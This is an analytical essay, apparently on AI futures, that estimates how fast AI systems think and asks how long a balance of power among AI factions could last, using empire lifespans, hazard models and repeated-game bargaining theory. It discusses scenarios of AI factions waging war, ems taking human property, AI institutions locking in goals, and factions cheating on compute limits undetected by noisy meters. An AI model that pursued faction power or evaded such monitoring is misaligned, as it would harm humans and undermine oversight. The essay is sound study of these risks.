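By a rough calculation, the copies probably spent most of their time reading, running tools and waiting rather than writing. They used 690 million tokens over eleven days, or about 726 a second. If 64 copies ran throughout, each averaged 11 tokens a second, whereas leading models usually produce 45 or more. On the same assumption, each hour that a copy ran replaced only about twenty minutes of an engineer's work. The port was fast because so many copies shared the work and ran around the clock, so it gives little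 evidence that any single copy worked faster than a person.

Forecasts of AI progress often measure total work, so k should not be inferred from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This is growth in the amount of work done, and it comes from more chips, more efficient programs and better models. A faction with 500 times the labour could study 500 possible treaties at once, but it would not get through the rounds of a single negotiation any sooner.

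### Do language models keep track of time?

Everything so far concerns how fast the models work by an outside clock. It is a separate question whether a model has any idea how much time has gone by. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, point out that a language model alternates between two states. While it waits for input it computes nothing, so it has no means of noticing whether a minute or a week has passed. While it writes, it could in principle estimate the time from the amount it has written:

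elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

They call the idea that models do something like this the Token-Time Hypothesis, and they ran three experiments on it with openly available models.

Wang and colleagues had six models read pairs of chatbot conversations and judge which response had taken longer to generate. They told the models that the same system had produced both responses at a constant speed, so the longer text was always the right answer. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers supplied token counts, accuracy rose to between 93% and 100%. They then kept the token counts but added false timestamps that gave the longer response the shorter duration, and scored answers by the timestamps. Accuracy fell to 16% and 13% for the two small models, and to 40% and 49% for two larger ones. Two models trained to reason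 at length before answering still scored 94% and 99%.

In another experiment, the same models answered 2,017 questions with and without a plea to hurry. With the plea, they shortened their answers by an average of 11% on easy common-sense questions, 8% on school mathematics and 6% on hard science questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. Five of the six models did slightly better on the science questions. A person in a real hurry would probably shorten their answers by more than a tenth.

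In the last experiment, a model had to find a bomb on an eight-by-eight grid before it went off. The model moved one square at a time, and every 500 tokens of reasoning took five seconds off the clock. Four larger models took part. Two reasoned more briefly as time ran out. One was brief from the start and barely changed. The fourth cut its reasoning sharply after the first move, but it also did this in a version of the game with no time limit.

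Wang and colleagues conclude that language models have some awareness of passing time, but none of their experiments required a model to notice time passing without being told. A more modest reading fits their results at least as well. A model could judge which response took longer from length alone, because it could have learned from its training data that longer texts take longer to write. The plea to hurry may work as a request to be brief, a possibility Wang and colleagues discuss. Before every move in the bomb game, the model could read how many seconds remained.

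The formula for estimating elapsed time from tokens works only if the model knows its own speed, which changes and cannot be worked out from the text it has written. If Astra had assumed 71 tokens a second while running at 45, it would have underestimated the elapsed time by more than a third.

A poor sense of time is probably a small handicap for an AI faction, because it can keep to a deadline by consulting a clock. When the timestamps in the first experiment were accurate, five of the six models judged durations better than they had without them, and the two reasoning models were right more than 99% of the time. All six models are also well behind the systems now in use, and Wang and colleagues tested no leading commercial models. A faction would have difficulty if its systems had no clock, or if a rival could falsify the one they used.

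A model does no thinking while it is idle between requests, so its k is zero during that time. The T in the subjective-time formula S = kT should therefore cover only the time when the system is running, unless k is already an average that includes the pauses, as it is for the Bun port.

### Assumed speeds and measured ones

Much larger speed-ups appear in writing about the future, but these are assumptions or forecasts, not measurements. Hanson's typical k of 1,000 is for ems and rests on his economic argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will likely drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, a speed-up of more than tenfold. That figure describes technological progress as a whole, and many systems working in parallel could produce it even if each thought no faster than a person.

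Physics would allow AI systems to think much faster. Sandberg estimated in 2018 that the switches in computers were about five orders of magnitude slower than the hard limits for ordinary matter. If engineers closed that gap completely and used all of the gain to run one chain of thought faster, a k of 15 would become 1.5 million. But developers can also use faster hardware to run a larger model at the old speed, run more copies, or let the model reason for longer before it answers, as Astra does at maximum effort. A user then gets a better answer but may wait longer for it. It is hard to predict how much future progress will go into speed, so extrapolating k from the growth of computing power seems unwise.

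For the most capable systems of late 2026, the evidence supports a k of roughly 10 to 40. Comparing text speed with human speech gives about 14 to 43, and the Bun port gives 8 to 33, depending on whether one counts the engineers' nights and weekends. The two ranges overlap partly by luck, since speech is an arbitrary baseline and the port was a single, very favourable job. On questions that people find easy, k can drop to 1 or below. Only the text speed of weaker models gives values in the hundreds, and none of these measurements covers bargaining or political judgement. At a k of 10 to 40, three AI factions that kept one another in check for ten months would have had between 8 and 33 years of politics, compared with more than eight centuries at k = 1,000.

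## Should historical lifespans of political orders be counted in subjective or calendar years?

The lifespans of past empires are an obvious starting point for guessing how long a balance among AI factions might last. In one well-known study, empires lasted 220 years on average. For minds that think 1,000 times as fast as humans (k = 1,000), that could mean 220 calendar years or 220 subjective years, which would pass in 80 calendar days. Historical records alone can't show which measure to use, because humans think at k = 1, so an empire's age was the same in subjective and calendar years.

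The better unit depends on what causes political orders to collapse. Plots, quarrels and misjudgements happen sooner in calendar time when everyone thinks faster, while the rate of earthquakes stays the same. If everyone thought a thousand times faster, plots would become the main danger even if they caused only a small share of past collapses, so subjective years are the better default. It is much less clear that AI factions would be as unstable per subjective year as human rulers were.

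### The hazard rate of an empire

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something which has lasted so far comes to an end. *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data* (2018) gives the standard formula:

r(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Here F(t) is the chance that the thing has ended by age t, so 1 − F(t) is the chance that it is still going, and f(t) is the rate of endings at that age. The hazard climbs steeply for adult humans, whose risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. If the hazard is instead a constant h, lifespans follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of lasting t years is e^(−ht) and the mean lifespan is 1/h.

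Empires seem closer to the constant case. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that an empire's rate of collapse did not depend on its age. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints his data, which cover 41 ancient empires with a mean lifespan of 220 years. The shortest, the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia, lasted 30 years, and Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted a thousand. A mean of 220 years implies a hazard of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an empire had a 63% chance of surviving its first century, and one that had stood for 500 years would last another 220 on average.

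Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires. Their mean lifespan was 298 years, or 277 without the few that lasted more than 1,500. The median was 210 years, close to the 207 expected from an exponential distribution with a mean of 298. The lifespans didn't differ significantly from that distribution in a standard test, though Ciliberti points out that this doesn't prove they follow it. He also estimated the mean from the data he tested, which makes the test easier to pass.

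The averages depend on what counts as a single empire. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium are one empire that lasted over a thousand years, but each Chinese dynasty is a separate empire. Elam lasts about two thousand years, twice as long as in Arbesman's table.

*The vulnerability of aging states*, a larger study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, covers 324 premodern states and reports that the risk of termination rises over the first two hundred years and then levels off. An article on Resilience says they found this pattern in two separate databases, so the constant hazard is probably a simplification, at least for young states. The averages agree fairly well, however. The same article mentions another recent study, of historical crises, in which the average polity lasted 201 years. At k = 1,000, lifespans of 200 to 298 subjective years come to between 73 and 109 calendar days. At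 the k of 10 to 40 that seems right for present systems, 220 subjective years would take between five and a half and 22 calendar years.

If states do weaken with age, whether to count that age in subjective or calendar years depends on what causes the decline. Scheffer's team suggests several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that let a few people extract wealth from the rest. Soil would wear out at the same pace however fast anyone thought, but an elite that thought faster could presumably rig an economy sooner. If the social causes dominate, an order at k = 1,000 would reach its dangerous age after about ten calendar weeks.

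### Adding the two kinds of risk

Some causes of collapse speed up with the minds involved and others don't, so a forecast needs a separate hazard rate for each. Let a be the hazard per subjective year, from plots, quarrels and misjudgements. Let b be the hazard per calendar year, from shocks that keep their own pace, such as droughts, or a law that a human government passes. A calendar year contains k subjective years, so the first group contributes ka to the hazard in each calendar year. If the two groups act independently, their hazards add, and

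mean calendar life = 1 / (ka + b)

Suppose that a is 1/220, the figure for empires, and that a calendar shock destroys an order of this kind once a decade on average, so b is 1/10 (an assumed rate). At k = 1,000, the order lasts 79 days, barely less than it would without calendar shocks. If a is a hundred times smaller, the order lasts 6.9 years, and calendar shocks are the larger danger.

| k | Mean calendar life if a = 1/220 | Mean calendar life if a = 1/22,000 |
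|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 years | 10 years |
| 40 | 3.5 years | 9.8 years |
| 1,000 | 79 days | 6.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 hours | 8 days |

Speeding up a political order shortens its life in calendar years but lengthens it in subjective years. With a = 1/220, the order in the first row lasts 9.6 subjective years, and the one at k = 1,000 lasts about 215. Faster minds fit far more politics between shocks that arrive on calendar time, until their own quarrels become the limit on how long the order lasts.

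History can't supply a and b separately. At k = 1 the formula reduces to 1/(a + b), so a mean of 220 years fixes only the sum of the two rates. Even so, the conclusion changes less than one might expect when the split changes:

| Share of the historical hazard that keeps to the calendar | Mean calendar life at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 80 days |
| Half | 160 days |
| 90% | 2.2 years |
| 99% | 20 years |
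| 99.9% | 110 years |
| All | 220 years |

Keeping the figure of 220 calendar years means assuming that almost no empire fell to anything faster thinking could have sped up. That is hard to believe, because Scheffer and colleagues list conquest and coups, along with earthquakes and droughts, among the immediate causes of collapse.

For AI factions, much of the risk of conquest belongs in a, because an invader that thinks as fast as its victim can plan the invasion a thousand times sooner. Physical limits would still slow the fighting itself. Historians, though, usually class conquest as an outside shock. Ciliberti does so when he models an empire's size as the result of natural growth, pressure from its neighbours and random outside events, such as massive invasions, climate crises and natural catastrophes. The model fits empires that lasted less than three centuries well without the outside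 events, so he infers that these come more than a few centuries apart.

The same is true of ordinary competition. Ciliberti suggests that old empires are no safer than young ones because their rivals keep adapting, so an empire has to keep improving just to hold its position. Evolutionary biologists call this the Red Queen effect. If every faction thinks faster, each has to respond to its rivals' improvements sooner, and the danger per calendar year rises for all of them.

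Adding the two rates also leaves out how causes combine. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on Scheffer's study, told Washington State University that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society. With one calendar shock a decade, an order at k = 1,000 would have ten thousand subjective years between shocks. It could prepare for the next one in that time, or it could become so brittle that a power cut would end it. The formula accounts for neither possibility, so its outputs are rough guides at best.

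### Caplan's argument about war with humans

Bryan Caplan applied subjective time to relations between ems and humans. In an assessment of Hanson's book for Econlib, he wrote that ems would live through years in a single day, so a small risk of conflict with humans in each em generation would add up to a very high risk within one human generation.

He gives no numbers, but it is easy to try some. Suppose that the risk of war is 1% per subjective generation of thirty years. At k = 1,000, two calendar years contain about 67 generations, and the chance of at least one war is

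1 − 0.99^67 ≈ 49%

Over a human generation of thirty calendar years, the chance would be nearly 100%, though Hanson doesn't expect the em era to last that long. To keep the two-year risk below 5%, the risk per em generation would have to be less than about one in 1,300. At k = 40, two years contain fewer than three generations, so a 1% risk in each gives a total risk of under 3%.

The 49% figure holds only if the risk stays the same each generation, and Caplan expects it to rise. Within a few generations, he argues, the ems would have a separate identity and social world. They would vastly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. If the risk started at 1% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point each generation, the total risk over two years would be about 95%. But habits of peace can also strengthen with practice. If the risk started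 at 1% and halved each generation, the total would never reach 2%.

Caplan limits the argument to ems that are psychologically like humans. If AIs turn out to be more like robots, he expects people to stay in charge of politics and business. He also thinks that employers would choose robot-like people to emulate, so he presents the war as what would follow if ems were as human-like as Hanson describes.

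Hanson is more hopeful. He grants that humans would look like easy targets, but so would retired ems, which run slowly. He thinks the institutions that keep peace among the strong could protect both groups, as they often protect weak people now. A fast em that hopes to retire has a reason to defend the laws that stop fast ems from robbing slower people and ems. If ems robbed humans, every em with savings would have cause to worry.

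This is a decent reason to think that the risk per em generation would be small, but it makes human safety depend on em society staying stable. Hanson accepts this. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) quotes a passage from his book saying that the protection may last only as long as em civilisation remains stable, and that nobody can offer much assurance of stability over tens of thousands of subjective years.

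If em civilisation collapsed at the rate of past empires, 1/220 per subjective year, its chance of lasting two calendar years at k = 1,000 without a collapse would be about one in 9,000. Not every collapse would ruin the humans, since property law often outlives a government. But if even one collapse in ten ended property law, the risk of humans losing their property within two years would still be about 60%. Ems would have to be far more stable than past empires for Hanson's protection to be worth much.

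### Rulers who need not die

AI rulers may be steadier than human ones. Human regimes have had to survive the deaths of their leaders, and each new generation brings new opinions. Finnveden and colleagues count ageing and death among the main reasons governments have failed to last. An AI system doesn't age, and with copies in many places it could survive an accident or an assassination.

Finnveden and colleagues also describe how an institution staffed by AI systems could keep its goals from drifting. Error-correcting codes, which let a computer detect and repair damaged data, could preserve an exact record of those goals for millions of years. When an unfamiliar question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, whose views would not have had time to change, and ask for its judgement. It could also take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different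 backgrounds. They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

This is the main objection to using human rates for AI factions, and its strength depends on how far a would fall. If a falls far enough, the lifespans of empires stop being a useful guide in either subjective or calendar years, and how long an order lasts depends on b.

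Removing death alone might not keep rulers in power much longer. Caplan has put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%, but Sandberg disagrees. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in 2018 (*Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*), he describes a statistical model of how political leaders lose power. The authoritarian leaders in his data stayed for about twelve years on average, and without ageing they would have stayed about four years longer. Their risk of losing power was high at first, when they had many enemies, then fell as they removed rivals, and later rose slowly, partly because of age. Most lost power to the people around them, and relatively few died at home in bed.

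Going from twelve years to sixteen lowers the hazard by a quarter. If the hazard of a whole political order fell by the same proportion, the 79-day order would last 104 days. One ruler's tenure is an imperfect proxy for the lifespan of an order, which can survive many changes of ruler. Still, a hundredfold reduction in *a* would have to come mostly from something other than immortality. The tests and votes that Finnveden and colleagues describe might achieve it, but nobody has run an institution that way, so there is no record to check.

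More importantly, their argument is about a different kind of order. They assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, able to make more loyal AI systems than there are humans and disloyal systems combined, and to watch all of them. A multipolar order has no such institution. They also list foreign intervention among the reasons past states fell, but rule it out by assuming something like a world government. Three rival factions could go to war within the first month even if each could keep its goals intact for a million years. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raised the same difficulty in a comment, asking whether values would hold if several AI institutions were in conflict.

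The argument about a single institution also has doubters. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as one of the weakest points of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

AI political orders also face causes of change that dynasties did not. A faction can copy its members, retrain them or replace them with a better model, any of which can change its goals. Copies of one system share its blind spots, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the others, and a majority vote among them won't correct the mistake. The values of a system that learns from experience may also drift. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to consist of many overlapping habits and intuitions, and that if the same is true of AI systems, new experiences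 might occasionally shift their values. They think an institution could probably prevent this, but say they can't rule out every source of drift.

How often replacement would unsettle a faction depends on who decides when to replace its systems. If a human company replaces them once a calendar year, then at k = 1,000 the faction changes leadership every thousand subjective years, less often than any human dynasty. At k = 20 it does so every twenty subjective years, much like a human monarchy. If the faction instead retrains itself whenever its rivals improve, and they improve every ten subjective years, then at k = 1,000 it would retrain about every four calendar days.

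A hazard rate that falls over time would change the forecast more than any of this. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution stable enough to last a few decades could use that time to secure the next few centuries. Suppose the internal hazard rate, a, starts at 1/220 per subjective year and halves every subjective century. The total internal risk is then finite, and the order has a 52% chance of never falling to internal causes. Speed would even help, since at k = 1,000 the first and most dangerous subjective century would pass in 37 calendar days. Sandberg's authoritarian leaders also had a falling hazard rate in their early years, but only because they removed their rivals, which would end the balance in a multipolar order.

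With fast minds, people would at least learn quickly whether a was low. An order has a 10% chance of lasting five hundred subjective years if a is 1/220, and a 98% chance if a is 1/22,000. At k = 1,000, those five hundred years take six calendar months. If an order among AI factions were still standing after that time, it would be decent evidence that the factions were steadier than human empires. That evidence would be much weaker once the factions retrained their systems, because the new systems might behave differently.

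### Did political orders get shorter when growth sped up?

Thinking speed may be the wrong basis for scaling the lifespans of political orders. Finnveden and colleagues attribute most wars and major shifts of power to social processes and technological progress, and they expect faster cognition to accelerate both. But technology need not speed up by the same factor as thought. If technological progress is the main reason political orders end, their lifespans should be measured in doublings of the economy. In the farming era, output doubled about every thousand years, so an empire's 220-year lifespan covered 0.22 of a doubling. If the economy doubled every month, 0.22 of a doubling would take less than a week.

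Industrialisation provides a rough test of whether political lifespans shrink as economic growth speeds up, because it cut the economy's doubling time about 67-fold without changing the speed of human thought. If political lifespans had shrunk in proportion, the average state would now last about three years and four months. Assuming a constant risk of ending, only one state in twenty would reach its tenth anniversary, but most present-day states are much older than that.

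Records of rulers allow a closer comparison. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, studied the emperors of China from 221 BCE to 1911 and found that their reigns ended at a constant rate throughout. Half of the reigns ended within ten years, which at a constant rate implies an average of a little over fourteen. Sandberg's figure for authoritarian leaders is about twelve years, whereas modern autocrats would last about eleven weeks if tenures had shortened in proportion as growth sped up.

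*Survival and longevity of European rulers* covers industrialisation more directly. It compares reigns in three periods between 1354 and the twentieth century, the last of which begins in 1750. Reigns became significantly shorter in southern and western Europe and stayed stable in the north and in the centre and east. Western Europe industrialised first, but growth may not explain its shorter reigns, because reigns also shortened in the south, which industrialised later, and did not shorten in the north. Western rulers also came to the throne at older ages over time, which left them fewer years to reign.

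Records of empires weakly suggest that later ones tended to be slightly shorter-lived. Discover found a correlation of −0.23 between an empire's date and its duration in Arbesman's data. But all of those empires belong to the farming era, when growth was slow, so industry can't be the reason. Ciliberti lists four empires that lasted only a few years, and three of them are modern: the First Mexican Empire, the Korean Empire and the Third Reich. That may reflect record-keeping more than politics, because a short-lived empire of the nineteenth century left documents, while many of its ancient equivalents have probably been forgotten.

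None of these comparisons isolates the effect of growth. The Chinese emperors and Sandberg's autocrats held different kinds of office in different countries, and Sandberg notes that leaders elsewhere usually leave after one or two terms, on a date set by law. Modern medicine keeps rulers alive longer, and railways and telegraphs let both governments and rebels act sooner. States also have fewer competitors. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) estimates that the effective number of separate political entities, weighted by population, has fallen from about a thousand to 15 over five thousand years. A state with fewer neighbours has fewer possible conquerors, but larger ones. Lists of fallen empires also omit surviving states, which makes recent lifespans look shorter than they are.

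These influences could hide a modest change in either direction, but to hide a 67-fold change they would have to be enormous and offset it almost exactly. So a political order among fast minds is unlikely to collapse within a week just because the economy doubles every month.

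## Does faster bargaining make a balance among AI factions more stable?

Estimating how long an AI political order would last from the history of empires assumes that fast minds would fall out about as often, per subjective year, as people did. They might fall out less often, because factions that think a thousand times as fast as people can also bargain a thousand times as fast. They could renegotiate after every small change in strength and respond to a broken promise within minutes. Whether this would make the balance more stable depends mainly on how impatient the factions are and how quickly each can detect cheating by the others.

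Economists and political scientists have formal models of both problems. The models concern states, cartels and business partners, but assume little about these parties except that they compare payoffs. The models should therefore fit AI factions about as well as they fit governments.

### What quick haggling can settle

War destroys things and leaves less to share, so some peaceful division would make both sides better off than fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, starts from three explanations by the political scientist James Fearon for why the sides don't always agree on one. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to lie about it. They may want something that nobody can divide. Or they may be unable to bind themselves to a deal that one of them will later want to break. Powell argues that an indivisible prize leads to war only because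 the sides can't bind themselves, which leaves information and commitment as the two underlying problems.

Faster bargaining should help when factions have private information about their strength. A faction unsure of its rival's strength can open with a low offer and raise it until the rival accepts. At k = 1,000, the two could exchange offers for ten subjective years in under four calendar days, perhaps before either had moved any equipment.

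But Powell doubts that private information explains the longest wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and Fearon observed that after a few years the fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve quite well. Learning more about an adversary can also lead to war. In Powell's account, after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Britain would have reached that conclusion sooner if the two sides had exchanged offers faster.

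### When a declining faction attacks

Commitment is the harder problem. In Powell's model, two factions share a prize worth 1 in every round. One of them is growing stronger, and its chance of winning a war is p(t) in this round and p(t+1) in the next. War destroys a fraction d of everything still to come, and the winner keeps the rest. Both factions give a payoff in the next round a weight of δ compared with the same payoff now, so a patient faction has a δ close to 1. With these payoffs, Powell's condition for the declining faction to attack becomes

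δ·p(t+1) − p(t) > d/(1 − d)

The left side grows with the speed at which power is shifting, and the right side with the amount that peace would save.

Suppose the rising faction's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.7 in one round, with δ = 0.95 and d = 0.2. The left side is 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.265 and the right side is 0.25, so the declining faction attacks. In today's terms, all the future prizes together are worth 20, and war would leave 16. If the declining faction attacks now, it has a 60% chance of winning and expects 9.6. If it waits, it can get at most 9.36, which is the whole prize this round plus whatever the rising faction could not later take by force.

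Both sides would prefer to split the 20 peacefully, with 10.5 for the declining faction and 9.5 for the rising one. But the declining faction can foresee that once the rising faction's chance of winning reaches 0.7, it could demand more, and nothing would hold it to the bargain.

If the same shift is spread over a thousand rounds and δ stays at 0.95, the rising faction's chance of winning grows by 0.0003 a round. The left side of the condition is then about −0.02, so the declining faction has no reason to attack. This is the best argument that fast bargaining would keep the peace. If factions strike a thousand deals while the balance of power shifts once, each deal has to account for only a tiny change, and the rising faction can make small concessions over many rounds in return for not being attacked.

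The argument fails when one faction makes a sudden breakthrough. If it finds a flaw in the encryption that its rival depends on, its chance of winning may jump from 0.4 to 0.7 between one offer and the next, and shorter rounds would not split that jump into smaller ones.

The same problem arises when the factions bargain over the sources of their strength. A concession of this kind makes the receiver stronger and leads to further demands, but Powell describes a result of Fearon's that the process stays peaceful as long as small concessions shift power only slightly. War becomes a danger when giving up a little more land, such as a mountain pass, changes the military balance at once. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of the prize, fighting is certain only if power jumps by at least d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 in the example. AI factions could hand over computing power one rack at a time, but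 giving up the only factory that makes an essential chip would be more like giving up the mountain pass.

### Why a slow shift can still cause a war

Leaving δ at 0.95 in the thousand-round example was a strong assumption. If each faction cares 5% less about a payoff one calendar year away, and that year is divided into a thousand rounds, then each faction's weight on the next round rises to about 0.99995 because that round comes so soon.

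Powell's reasoning extends to a shift that takes n rounds. The most the rising faction can offer is the whole prize for those n rounds, since after that it will accept no less than it could win by force. Peace breaks down at some point if

δⁿ·p(t+n) − p(t) > d/(1 − d)

With a thousand rounds in a calendar year, δⁿ is again 0.95 and the left side 0.265, so the extra rounds make no difference. In a formal analysis of preventive war, Krainin (2015) similarly found that a relatively slow shift in power can cause a war if it persists, and that the war may come only after a delay.

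So the effect of speed depends on whether impatience runs on calendar or subjective time, and on what sets the pace of the shift. Building power stations takes calendar time, while designing better software mostly takes thought. The table uses the same values as before, so a figure above 0.25 means war. The factions discount the future by 5% per year of either calendar or subjective time.

| Shift in power | All at k = 1 | k = 1,000, impatience in calendar time | k = 1,000, impatience in subjective time |
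|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one calendar year at any speed | 0.265 (war) | 0.265 (war) | Below 0 (peace) |
| Takes ten years of thinking | 0.019 (peace) | 0.300 (war) | 0.019 (peace) |

Speed prevents a war only if power shifts in calendar time and the factions discount the future in subjective time. The declining faction then gets a thousand subjective years of concessions before the shift, and it hardly cares what happens afterwards. If the shift comes from thinking and the factions discount in calendar time, speed causes a war that slower minds would have avoided. A shift that requires ten years of thinking then takes less than four days, and the declining faction cares almost as much about the end of the week as about today.

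AI factions could be impatient in subjective time, calendar time, or both. Ems are copies of human minds, so they would probably tire of waiting in subjective time. Investment gives factions a reason to discount in calendar time, since resources they already hold can grow with the economy. If output doubles every month, a faction with chips today can have twice as many next month, however long a month feels to it. Anyone discounts a future they may not live to see, so the hazard rate of the political order adds to impatience in both subjective and calendar time.

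An AI system might also have almost no impatience. That sounds reassuring, but in this model it is dangerous. As δ approaches 1, Powell's condition for war becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the total increase in the rising faction's chance of winning. With d = 0.2, a perfectly patient faction would fight to prevent any shift larger than 0.25, even one that was centuries away.

This probably overstates the danger, because it assumes everyone knows the shift is coming. Forecasts of power are uncertain, and a faction that expected to decline might make the next breakthrough itself. The longer the shift takes, in thinking as well as in calendar time, the more chances there are for the forecast to be wrong.

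### Keeping a promise when cheating is visible

Patience helps much more when factions have to keep a promise to one another. Suppose two factions agree to limit the computing power they use for military research. Each gains 2 per round if both comply and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gains 4 and the other loses 1. In a single round, each does better by cheating no matter what the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

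Repetition changes the incentives. Suppose each faction sees what the other did and stops cooperating for good after one breach. Complying for ever is worth 2/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 4 once and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good whenever

δ ≥ 1/2

Under the folk theorem, the general version of this result, patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Fudenberg and Maskin proved it for all games between two players who discount the future, and with some qualifications for games with more players. But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Two factions that both cheat in every round are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to comply.

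Frequent moves should make cooperation easier, since a cheater gains for less time before the other side responds. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) cites an experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea in which pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma for sixty seconds and could see each other's moves. The median rate of cooperation was as high as 90% when players could change their move almost continuously, but close to zero when they could choose only once.

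That experiment made moves more frequent without changing how fast the players thought. Making the players think faster has the same effect only if they discount by calendar time. If two factions meet once every subjective month and discount by subjective time, δ is the same at k = 1,000 as at k = 1, and so is the temptation to cheat. If they discount by both, speed helps only up to a limit. With discount rates of 4% per calendar year and 1% per subjective year, the weight on the next subjective year rises from about 0.95 at k = 1 to about 0.99 at k = 1,000, which is roughly the maximum at any speed.

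Subjective impatience does real harm when a cheater's rival needs calendar time to find out. In the example, cheating pays 4 per round instead of 2 until the other side notices, so the agreement holds only if the factions give the time after detection at least half of the total weight. At a discount of 5% a year, this sets a limit on how long detection can take:

| k | Longest detection time, calendar impatience | Longest detection time, subjective impatience |
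|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 years | 13.5 years |
| 40 | 13.5 years | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 13.5 years | 5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 13.5 years | 7 minutes |

An inspector who needs a week to visit a site could enforce the agreement in every row of the middle column. In the right-hand column, when k = 1,000, the same inspector would arrive too late, because punishment nineteen subjective years away is too distant to deter anyone.

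The two hoped-for benefits of fast bargaining therefore depend on opposite assumptions about how factions discount the future. If they discount it by subjective time, a declining faction is less likely to attack over a shift in power that happens in calendar time, but agreements that depend on slow inspections become weaker. Discounting by calendar time strengthens cooperation but does not protect against preventive war.

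### Two data centres and a noisy meter

The argument so far assumes that a faction that detects cheating knows for certain that it happened. But evidence about a rival's computing is likely to be ambiguous, and when it is, acting more often can make cooperation harder, even for very patient factions.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that people tend to treat as one: lowering the interest rate, which amounts to making the partners more patient; letting them change their actions more often; and reporting accumulated information sooner. All three have the same effect if the partners can observe each other's actions perfectly. With imperfect monitoring the effects differ, so making the partners more patient is no longer the same as letting them act more often.

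Suppose two factions have each promised not to run secret training jobs in their data centres, and each judges the other by the total electricity their two sites draw from a shared grid. Weather and ordinary work make this total vary. Over a full day, a secret job raises the reading by two standard deviations (twice the typical size of the random swings). If the factions treat any reading more than one standard deviation above normal as a breach, they raise a false alarm on 16% of days without a secret job and catch 84% of days with one.

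At k = 1,000, a subjective day lasts 86 seconds. Random swings partly cancel out over a calendar day but have little time to do so in 86 seconds, so a secret job raises the reading by only 0.06 standard deviations. The same rule would raise an alarm in 16% of honest intervals and 17% of dishonest ones, which makes it almost useless. If the factions raised the threshold until false alarms were again limited to 16% of honest days, then with a thousand separate tests a day they would catch a secret job that ran all day only about 20% of the time.

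Sandberg makes the physical version of this point, that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor. Light and sound arrive at a fixed rate, so a sensor that takes more readings per second collects less light or sound in each one. A thermal camera pointed at a rival's cooling towers would have much the same problem.

The factions can agree to wait and judge a whole day's readings together, but they can't stop reading the meter in the meantime. If the reading is low at noon, each faction knows it can probably cheat in the afternoon without setting off the alarm. If it is high, each can cut back on cheating and hope that the other will too. Since each expects the other to do part of the cutting back, each has more reason to cheat in the morning.

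Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, model two firms trying to keep prices high by limiting output. They prove that collusion is impossible if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, the firms can react to it quickly, and it depends only on their total output, so they can't use it to identify the cheat. When the firms make decisions very frequently, false alarms set off so many price wars that the losses wipe out all the gains from cooperating. This is true even if the firms can pay each other compensation.

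In this model, firms approach perfect cooperation as they become more patient if the interval between decisions stays the same, but cooperation disappears as the interval shrinks towards zero. Profits are highest at an intermediate interval, long enough for some evidence to accumulate but too short for a firm to gain much by cheating.

Cooperation also depends on the kind of evidence players receive. Pearce and colleagues, as summarised by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, studied news that comes as separate events. If an event is a sign of cheating, such as the discovery of an undeclared chip store, the players can punish it, and some cooperation survives even when they act very often. If events are signs of good behaviour, such as results from a joint research project, the absence of one in any short interval is almost no evidence of cheating. Cooperation then fails in the equilibria Pearce and colleagues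 studied, in which both players behave alike.

Cartels have found ways round the problem. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe the producers of lysine, an amino acid, who first set a target price, which didn't hold. European executives blamed the American company ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but its representative replied that one could "point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and any company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Monthly reporting allowed evidence to accumulate and showed which companies were overselling.

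AI factions could do the same by metering each data centre separately and publishing the readings once a day. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin 1994) shows that patient players can cooperate despite noisy evidence if cheating by one player leaves a different statistical trace from cheating by another. Separate meters would help meet that condition. But Sannikov and Skrzypacz warn that separate signals help much less when they are highly correlated, as readings from two meters might be during a heat wave.

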